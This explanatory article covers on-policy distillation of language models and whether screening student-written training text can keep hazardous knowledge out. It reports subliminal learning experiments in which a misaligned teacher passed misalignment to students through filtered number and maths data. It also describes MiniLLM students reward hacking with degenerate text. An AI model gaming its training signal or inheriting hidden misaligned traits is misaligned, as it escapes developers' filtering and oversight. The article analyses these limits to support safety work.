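# On-policy distillation and the screening of student-written text for hazards

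## Distillation on the student's own text, and why a filter might miss something

On-policy distillation is a method for training one language model, the student, using another, the teacher. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher, whose parameters stay frozen, processes that answer and returns a score for every word or fragment of a word in it. The training program then shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Developers, including the makers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, use the method mainly to give small, cheap models some of the abilities of large ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on screening training text to keep dangerous material out of a model, because the student wrote all the text it trains on and the teacher supplies only numbers.

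### Tokens, logits and distillation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-160M, a small open model that features in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. From the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. (Dividing the logits by a temperature beforehand makes the probabilities flatter or sharper.) The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process. The finished text shows only the token picked at each position, so a reader can't see the probabilities of the other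 50,303.

Distillation uses those invisible numbers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a trained classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers are also informative. The classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student trained to match these relative probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises.

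In an experiment from "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", researchers trained a small student network to match a large teacher on handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set correctly. When the researchers raised a single parameter, the student's bias towards answering "3", it classified 98.6% of them correctly. They chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the figure. The student had presumably learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to some of the 2s and 8s. Anyone who searched the student's training images for 3s would have found none.

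A student model can learn from a teacher by training to predict the teacher's written answers token by token, or by training to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that training on text has the practical advantage of not needing access to the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's post *On-Policy Distillation* points out that both methods have the same target, because text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of its distribution. But training on text gives the student only one token per position, while matching distributions gives it tens of thousands of probabilities, nearly all for tokens that don't appear at that position in the text.

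### Whose text the student learns from

Either way, the probabilities depend on a prefix that some model or person has to write. In off-policy distillation, the prefixes come from the teacher or from a fixed dataset. This leads to exposure bias, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines as the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and having to continue from the model's own output in use. For example, a student trained only to continue a strong teacher's algebra gets no practice at continuing after an early mistake, though its own algebra will contain such mistakes.

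Such errors can compound. Song and Zheng trace this concern to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm by Ross and colleagues for training a learner to imitate an expert. If the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step along the expert's path, the worst-case total error over T steps grows with εT² rather than εT. For example, a student that makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 1,000-token answer. If each mistake ruins everything after it, the average answer contains about 50 ruined tokens.

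DAgger's remedy is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached. On-policy distillation does this with text. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose superb moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to language models with a method called generalized knowledge distillation, as did MiniLLM the same year with its own method.

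Song and Zheng call text on-policy only if the current student wrote it. Under this definition, an answer from an earlier version of the student is off-policy, even if the teacher gives it a new score.

It is unclear how much exposure bias hurts in practice. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, changing only the source of the training text. The best on-policy setting averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%, but students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also reports that well-tuned off-policy training can match on-policy training, though it grants that exposure bias remains a concern.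 A developer who returned to teacher-written text in order to screen it might therefore not lose much accuracy, though screening that text has its own problems.

### A student that never read about medicine

Developers filter training data because an ability is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medicine. They used it as a harmless stand-in for subjects like bioweapons because they could not afford to train models large enough to show the dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text, and the researchers kept their models from learning to predict those tokens. Their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, then did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in subjects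 further from medicine. One model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over.

Suppose a developer distils such a student on-policy from a teacher trained on unfiltered text. The aim is to improve, say, the student's prose and arithmetic, and the prompts have nothing to do with medicine. A text screen, which might be a word list, a classifier or another language model acting as judge, checks every rollout (a piece of text that the student samples in training) and discards any with medical content. It discards very few, because the student can write hardly any medical content.

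One rollout is a travel diary with the line "My head ached after the flight, so I got some rest." Nothing in that line would justify filtering it out. But the teacher's distribution for the last word included "ibuprofen" as well as "rest", and if the training loss uses the whole distribution, the student moves towards both. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* similarly observes that matching probabilities can expose a student to the teacher's probabilities for animal words even when the text mentions no animals. The safety question is whether the student can gain medical knowledge this way even when every word of its training text has been screened.

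### Forward and reverse KL

How hard the training pulls the student towards "ibuprofen" depends on how the loss measures the gap between two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write T(v) and S(v) for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and sum over the vocabulary:

forward KL = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / S(v)]

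reverse KL = Σ S(v) · log [S(v) / T(v)]

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so the student pays heavily for missing anything the teacher favours. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability. There the student pays for writing what the teacher finds unlikely, and tokens it hardly ever picks count for little. Here is what happens with a vocabulary of just two tokens, "rest" and "ibuprofen":

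| Teacher's probability of "ibuprofen" | Student's probability of "ibuprofen" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first two rows, the student gives a low probability to a word that the teacher would use half the time. As the student's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, forward KL more than doubles, and it would keep growing without limit if the probability fell further. Reverse KL barely changes. It is above zero because it does penalize the student's overuse of "rest". In the last row, the student often names a drug that the teacher considers unlikely, and reverse KL is larger than forward KL. According to the gradient formulas in Piskorz and colleagues, forward KL pushes up the student's logit for "ibuprofen" in the second row more than 500 times as hard as reverse KL does.

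Developers usually pair on-policy distillation with reverse KL and off-policy distillation with forward KL. One reason is convenience, since a token the student has just sampled gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL without the rest of the distribution. But the source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, forward KL gave 71% to 73% accuracy whoever wrote the text, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%, and much of that variation came from the learning rate. A developer who cares only about accuracy might well choose forward KL on the student's own text, but this combination also trains the student most strongly towards whatever it lacks.

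### Facts, skills and dispositions

A developer may want to keep three kinds of things out of a model. A fact is a specific item, such as the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen. A skill is the ability to complete a task with many steps, such as getting from a list of symptoms to a diagnosis. A disposition is a tendency, such as recommending pills to anyone who mentions being tired, and it requires almost no knowledge.

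O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give a reason to distinguish knowledge from dispositions. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the pretraining text of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Filtering out toxic text worked much less well for other groups, whose filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can show a propensity without precise knowledge.

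Their reasoning concerns text, though, and probabilities can leak facts that the text leaves out. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned one of three labels to each point in a set on a plane, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained a teacher network until it had memorised them all. A student trained on 60% of the points with only their labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than guessing. When it was trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, it got about 50% right. It is hard to say how far this carries over to large language models. The leak grows with the temperature, and in a small transformer they also tested, it vanished at low enough temperatures.

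### Subliminal learning

For dispositions, the best-known evidence is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that shows no sign of the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published the following April as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They discarded everything that was not plain numbers in the right format, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

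In a more serious version of the experiment, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers dropped any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of teachers that weren't misaligned. They then repeated the experiment with worked maths problems instead of numbers. They used an answer check and a model judge to remove 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, and the student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

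A more attentive judge would probably not have helped. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's stated preferences did not change, so a model does not seem able to pick up the signal by reading. Teachers reliably passed on their preferences only to students from the same base model or a closely matched one, although Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that later work has found transfer between different models when the prompts are varied. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations.

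In all these language-model experiments the teacher wrote the training text, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes it. But Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds regardless of where the data comes from. Suppose teacher and student start from identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. A student that then imitates the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, moves in a direction that never works against that goal and almost always serves it. Because the theorem covers only one small step and real training takes thousands, the team also tested small image classifiers. The student received random inputs containing no digits and learned to match a few extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It then classified handwritten digits with high accuracy, provided it had started from the teacher's initial parameters or from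 ones that behaved the same way.

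## How generalized knowledge distillation and MiniLLM work

Generalized knowledge distillation and MiniLLM differ in how they use the teacher's probabilities to update the student and in where the training text comes from. In some settings of both methods, the teacher generates part of that text, so a text screen can check some of the teacher's own output.

### Generalized knowledge distillation

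Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) needs a frozen teacher, a student that can already write passable answers, and a dataset of prompts with answers. The developer picks a divergence and a number λ between 0 and 1, which Agarwal and colleagues call the student data fraction. Each training step then runs like this:

1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the program takes a batch of prompts and answers from the dataset.
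2. Both models process the text and return a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. The program computes the divergence between the two distributions at each position and averages it over the answer.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to make that average smaller.

Over many steps, this amounts to minimising

loss = (1 − λ) · (mean divergence on dataset answers) + λ · (mean divergence on the student's answers)

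With λ = 0 this is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and with λ = 1 the student writes all the training answers. At λ = 0.5, about half the batches come from the dataset. People may have written the dataset's answers, but if a developer has only prompts, the teacher can write them.

The divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise between them, the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence JSD(β). It compares each model with a blend of the two, M(v) = β · T(v) + (1 − β) · S(v), where T and S again stand for teacher and student:

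JSD(β) = β · Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / M(v)] + (1 − β) · Σ S(v) · log [S(v) / M(v)]

As β approaches 0, JSD(β) divided by β approaches forward KL. When β is close to 1, the gradients behave like those of reverse KL. Unlike forward and reverse KL, JSD(β) stays bounded even if one model gives a token zero probability and the other gives it a high one.

This bound also weakens the push toward tokens the student almost never predicts. In the travel diary, as the student's probability of "ibuprofen" falls from 1% to 0.01%, forward KL more than doubles, but JSD(0.1) rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. At 0.01%, forward KL pushes up the student's logit for "ibuprofen" almost 900 times as hard as JSD(0.1) does, and even reverse KL pushes harder than JSD(0.1). So JSD with a small β behaves like forward KL only where the student's probability isn't far below β times the teacher's.

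GKD also deliberately omits part of the gradient. Changing the student's parameters changes both its probabilities at each position of the current text and which texts it will write next. GKD differentiates only the first effect and treats the rollout as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues took this approach from imitation learning and report that it keeps training stable and computationally efficient. However, it does not directly train the student to avoid prefixes on which it and the teacher will later disagree. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, calls this partial gradient a semi-gradient.

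Since the student already writes answers during training, a developer can also reward the good ones. Training then maximises (1 − α) · reward − α · divergence, and α = 1 gives plain distillation. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on news summaries, with a reward from a separate model that scored whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than those of its teacher, a model 12 times larger. A developer could presumably use a hazard classifier as the reward, but it would score only what the student wrote, as a text screen does.

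The main experiments used T5, a family of Google models that are tiny by present standards. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in English-to-German translation and 1.9 times as much in school arithmetic. In summarisation, the smallest student trained with on-policy GKD on 5% of the articles, without any reference summaries, did better than with ordinary distillation on the whole dataset. The best divergence varied by task. Forward KL did well in arithmetic, versions of JSD did best in translation, and reverse KL was much better than forward KL when the students trained on a broad mix of instructions.

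### MiniLLM and the sequence-level gradient

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) minimises reverse KL because a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL trains the student to cover all of it anyway, so the student ends up giving probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce. *MiniLLM* minimises reverse KL over whole answers instead of one position at a time.

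The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Let y_t be the token the student wrote at position t, and let

r_t = log T(y_t) − log S(y_t)

be the log-ratio at that position, which is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. For rollouts of N tokens, the sequence-level reverse KL is the average of −(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) over everything the student might write.

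MiniLLM differentiates both effects of a parameter change, including the effect on what the student writes. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Changing the parameters changes the log-ratios themselves. This contributes nothing on average. The student's probabilities at a position always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log S(y_t) over the student's own choices is zero.
2. It also changes how often the student writes each rollout. By a standard identity from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, the right update for a rollout is its total log-ratio times ∇ log S(rollout).
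3. The term ∇ log S(rollout) is a sum over tokens. Each token's ∇ log S(y_t) is therefore multiplied by the total of all the log-ratios in the rollout.
4. The log-ratios before position t are already settled when the student picks y_t, so their contribution averages out to zero for the same reason as in step 1.

This leaves

update ∝ Σ_t (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_N) · ∇ log S(y_t)

So the program raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the teacher's verdict on that token and on everything after it.

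Most current implementations keep only the first term in the bracket:

update ∝ Σ_t r_t · ∇ log S(y_t)

Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 is 54", with "7 × 8" as a single token, and the log-ratios are as in the second column. (The numbers are invented.)

| Token | Log-ratio | Sequence-level weight | Token-level weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 8" | +0.2 | −2.7 | +0.2 |
| "is" | +0.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
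| "54" | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The sequence-level update makes "is" less likely, although nothing was wrong with it. In other rollouts "is" comes before "56" and isn't penalized, so the error cancels out over enough rollouts, but until then it adds noise to the updates. Sometimes an early token does lead to later mistakes. If the student tends to go wrong after opening with a guess, the sequence-level weights will discourage the guess, and the token-level weights may not.

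The token-level update accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the log-ratios and gradients are bounded, the worst-case variance grows with N² for the token-level update and N⁴ for the sequence-level one, where N is the rollout length. Making rollouts ten times longer therefore multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. The paper also includes a toy experiment that shrinks later log-ratios by a factor γ per step, so that γ = 0 gives the token-level update and γ = 1 the sequence-level one. A larger γ generally brought higher variance, and at γ = 1 the learner drifted without consistently approaching its target. Neither result measures the gap for a real language model, but developers have mostly settled on the token-level update.

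Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that dropping the later log-ratios and keeping only r_t is equivalent, on average, to treating the student's prefixes as fixed, which GKD does by not differentiating through sampling. Apart from how each weights answers of different lengths, GKD with λ = 1 and reverse KL therefore has the same average update as the token-level policy gradient, even though one looks like supervised learning and the other like reinforcement learning. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses half the squared log-ratio as the loss. The gradient of this loss is −r_t · ∇ log S(y_t), so gradient descent again gives the token-level update.

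Piskorz and colleagues add that reverse KL on the student's own text equals the sequence-level reverse KL in value if the program sums over positions. If the program instead averages over each answer's length, as GKD does, tokens in short answers count for more, and the two values are generally no longer equal.

The choice of gradient matters when a screen masks flagged tokens instead of discarding the whole rollout. With the token-level update, masking a token removes its log-ratio from training. With the sequence-level update, that log-ratio is also part of the weight of every earlier token, so the developer has to remove it from those weights too.

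### MiniLLM's three stabilisers

Gu and colleagues kept the sequence-level gradient and added three devices to make it usable.

**Single-step decomposition** separates r_t from the later log-ratios. The average of r_t over the student's possible choices depends only on the two distributions at that position, so the program can compute it exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Only the later log-ratios still depend on which tokens the student picked. MiniLLM therefore uses the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including those the student did not pick, as full-vocabulary GKD does.

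**Length normalisation** counters a bias towards short answers. The average log-ratio at each position is the negative of the reverse KL there, so it is never positive, and a long answer accumulates more penalty than a short one. Without normalisation, students learned to return empty responses. MiniLLM divides the sum of later log-ratios by roughly the number of tokens left.

**Teacher-mixed sampling** deals with reward hacking, where a student earns good scores with bad text. Small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as one phrase repeated over and over, to which the teacher gave high probabilities. So MiniLLM draws each token from a blend of the two models:

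sampling probability = 0.2 · T(v) + 0.8 · S(v)

It then corrects for the teacher's involvement by multiplying the update by the student's probability of the chosen token divided by the blend's.

In the travel diary, with the teacher at 50% and the student at 0.01%, the blend gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 10%. The word would appear there in one of every 10,000 rollouts from the student alone, but in one of every ten from the blend, which gives a text screen more chances to catch it. If the screen misses the word, the correction shrinks the update at that position to about a thousandth of its uncorrected size.

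The correction works less well for the text after the word. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, so everything after "ibuprofen" would also count for about a thousandth. Gu and colleagues found that this product made training too noisy and kept only the ratio for the current token. The next sentence, which may well be about the dose, therefore counts in full on average, and the student is trained on how to continue a medical passage that it would almost never have started.

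Gu and colleagues removed the stabilisers one at a time while distilling GPT-2 from 1.5 billion parameters to 125 million. With the full method, the student scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The score fell to 23.7 without single-step decomposition, 20.4 without teacher mixing and 14.7 without length normalisation. Reverse KL fell during training even in the runs that scored poorly, so a falling loss is weak evidence that a student is learning anything useful. It fell in those runs because the students produced short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability.

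The main MiniLLM experiments trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families on about 12,500 human-written instructions and answers. GPT-4 graded the results against reference answers. On one test set, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student scored 60.7% of the reference total with MiniLLM, compared with 51.0% after training on teacher-written answers and 70.3% for the 13-billion-parameter teacher. Gu and colleagues also measured the extra error from exposure bias, which kept growing along the answer with the older methods but stopped growing after about 150 tokens with MiniLLM.

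Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable because it needs none of these techniques. Later practice mostly supports their claim on the gradient, but the degenerate text has reappeared in token-level training too.

### Who writes the training text

MiniLLM also involves text from outside the rollouts. Before distillation starts, the program fine-tunes the student on the human-written answers. During distillation it keeps adding an ordinary next-token loss on pretraining documents, so that the student doesn't lose its general abilities. Counting these, the authorship looks like this:

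| Method | Who writes the text in the loss |
|---|---|
| GKD, λ = 0 | People or the teacher |
| GKD, λ between 0 and 1 | The student in a fraction λ of the batches, people or the teacher in the others |
| GKD, λ = 1 | The student |
| MiniLLM | Teacher and student together, token by token, plus the authors of the pretraining documents |

A clean result from a text screen means something different in each row. If the teacher wrote the text, a dangerous passage may contain knowledge that the student lacks, and discarding the passage keeps the student from training on it. If the student wrote the text, the screen can find only what the student was already able to write. A developer who moves from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 will probably see fewer flagged passages, partly because the teacher no longer writes any of the text, though it still scores every position.

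A developer should record λ and any teacher mixing alongside the screen's results, because a low rate of flagged text is hard to interpret without those settings.

### When the method fails

Most of the 2026 research on failures concerns the pure on-policy, token-level version. One persistent problem is that the student has difficulty learning tokens it never samples. Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which marks the end of an answer with a different special token. The teacher's scores lowered the probability of the student's end marker, but the student rarely sampled the teacher's marker and so didn't learn to use it. As a result, its answers grew longer and more repetitive.

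The usual diagnostics missed this collapse because the student and teacher still agreed closely at each position, which Zhang and colleagues call spurious agreement. They had the teacher continue some of the student's unfinished answers. The teacher seldom repeated itself when it started from the original prompt, but it did so much more often when the student had already started looping, so its scores at that point do little to discourage the loop. Aligning the two end markers, or leaving them out of the loss, prevented the collapse.

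Fu and colleagues found a related problem when the teacher and student split the same text into different tokens. The teacher then gives a low score to text it would have written itself using other tokens. In their maths experiments, standard token-level training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's average score from 28.2% to 36.4%. Leaving the problematic special tokens out of the loss brought it to 40.7%, and scoring several of the teacher's preferred tokens at each position brought it to 41.7%. The teacher scored 56.0%.

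Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* why it is hard to teach a student tokens it almost never produces. Under reverse KL, the gradient on each token's logit is proportional to the student's current probability for that token. They conclude that a teacher can strengthen continuations to which the student already gives some probability, but can do little to introduce new ones in a single step. This limit appears to offer some protection against the transfer of hazardous knowledge, at least for specific facts.

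Unfortunately, developers have good reason to replace reverse KL in some places. Zhang and colleagues propose switching to forward KL at positions where the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. Across three student sizes, this raised average maths accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points over the standard method. A developer could make the switch purely to stop students from rambling and unintentionally weaken whatever protection reverse KL offered.

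Updating a student on one token also affects other tokens. When Zhang and colleagues updated a student on a single position, the written token almost always moved in the direction of its score. In ordinary training, with many positions in each update, it did so only about half the time, because all positions share the same parameters and the others often outweighed it. In one batch, the student's end marker accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 selected positions had on each other. A token's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence of where its update will have an effect.

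Noise also makes training unstable. *KL for a KL* (2026) attributes the noise to estimating the divergence from a single sampled token, and proposes subtracting a baseline from the log-ratio. A baseline that depends only on the prefix reduces the noise without changing the average update.

A student does not always learn more from a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled two teachers of similar ability in maths into R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher, JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model as the student after further reinforcement learning. It learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B, although that teacher was larger and slightly better. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a similar style to the student and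 have abilities beyond what the student's earlier training offered.

Li and colleagues then ran the distillation backwards, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation seems to copy a teacher's way of reasoning whether or not it helps. If the same holds for behaviour, a student with careful safety training could lose some of its safe behaviour by learning from a teacher without that training. This is a guess, since they tested only maths.

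Li and colleagues varied the maximum rollout length and found that 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable in its later stages. At 15,000, the instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning. Li and colleagues also had the teacher finish answers that the student had started. After 1,000 tokens by the student, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's own, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. Late in a long answer, the teacher is therefore scoring text that it could continue only slightly better than the student.

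Even on short answers, little of the teacher's signal seems to help the student answer correctly. Armandpour and colleagues used tens of thousands of extra rollouts per question to estimate which next tokens raised a student's chance of a correct answer. They then compared the ideal update, which favors those tokens, with the update from distillation. For Qwen3-0.6B on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is no relation, was 0.044 on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.011 on those that ended in a right one. Some of the gap must be estimation error, but many of the disagreements they found were matters of style, such as "four" versus "4". A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss most of what the student is learning.

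The most common fix for a poor match between student and teacher is a cold start, in which the student first trains on text that the teacher wrote. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher write 200,000 answers, fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter student on them, and then began on-policy distillation. The student performed clearly better than one that had skipped this stage. According to Zhang and colleagues, a cold start helps because it makes the student likely enough to sample the teacher's preferred tokens for the later scores to have an effect. The developer can screen the teacher's answers like any other text, but the student might learn to write any hazardous content that the screening misses, and the on-policy stage can then reinforce it.

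## How Qwen3, Thinking Machines and later developers use the method

Developers first used on-policy distillation at scale to make small models cheaply. By late 2026 they were also using it to merge several specialised models into one. Many of these pipelines first train the student on text that another model wrote, then on text the student writes itself.

### Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn a pretrained model into a finished one. The flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages: fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuning to answer with or without visible reasoning, and more reinforcement learning on over 20 tasks, such as following instructions and matching users' preferences. The six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, skipped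 these stages and learned from the flagships in two phases.

In the off-policy phase, the flagship models wrote answers both with and without reasoning, and the small models trained on that text. In the on-policy phase, the student answered prompts with or without reasoning, and the training program moved the student's logits towards a flagship's by minimising a KL divergence. The description doesn't specify the divergence's direction. Matching logits suggests that the program used many tokens at each position, not just the one the student wrote.

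The small models therefore learned how to respond to users, as well as how to do maths, from the flagships. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that they even learned to switch between the two modes this way. Whatever a flagship learned about users' preferences in its last stage of training could reach a small model only through the flagship's answers and probabilities.

The Qwen team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by using each method to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the off-policy phase. Both runs used only maths and coding prompts. AIME is an American maths competition for school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming and GPQA-Diamond tests advanced science. Pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

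| | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores for about a tenth of the computing time. The 1,800 hours presumably leave out the cost of training the teacher, so the saving is only available to someone who already has one. Science scores rose by almost 8 points although none of the prompts were about science, which suggests that the subject of the prompts is a poor guide to what will improve. (Reinforcement learning had a similar but smaller effect.)

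The pass@64 rows are more directly relevant to hazards. The Qwen team interpret them as evidence that distillation expands what the student can do, whereas reinforcement learning only made it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. If they are right, the teacher's scores can add abilities that the student never showed in 64 tries. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain is only one extra problem in 2024 and one in 2025, which is too small to settle whether they are right.

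The team used strong-to-weak distillation, its name for the two-phase scheme, again for the small vision-language models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

### The Thinking Machines recipe

In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce the Qwen3 result on Tinker, its training service for outside developers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, by default 64 prompts with four answers each. The program records the log-probability the student gave to every token it wrote.
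2. The program sends the rollouts to the teacher, which returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens. The teacher generates no text, so this takes a single pass.
3. At each position, the program subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. The result is a one-token estimate of the reverse KL, and its negative is the reward for that token.
4. A standard reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

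Thinking Machines uses sampled-token scoring with the token-level update. The lab found that also counting later rewards did not improve performance. Many reinforcement learning programs already penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, and converting one to on-policy distillation can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher. The student doesn't have to finish its answers, because each token gets its reward separately.

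For its reasoning experiment, the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers by QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model from the Qwen team, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher-written answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed about 9 times less compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to write them. Both figures depend on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, which may not hold.

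A second experiment compared distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Distillation brought the copy to the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, the lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The lab argues that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy afterwards is easy. The same argument would apply to an undesirable strategy.

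The lab then repeated the distillation with one prompt, which asked for the limit of an expression with cube roots. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it over 20 steps and roughly matched the teacher's score on AIME 2024. A reviewer who read both the prompt and the rollouts would have seen one calculus exercise and thousands of attempts at it, but not most of the maths at which the student was improving. The student had fairly little to learn, though, because the teacher was the same base model with some extra training.

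### Restoring lost behaviour

Thinking Machines Lab also used on-policy distillation to repair a model. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, but fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them damaged its ability to follow instructions:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
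| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

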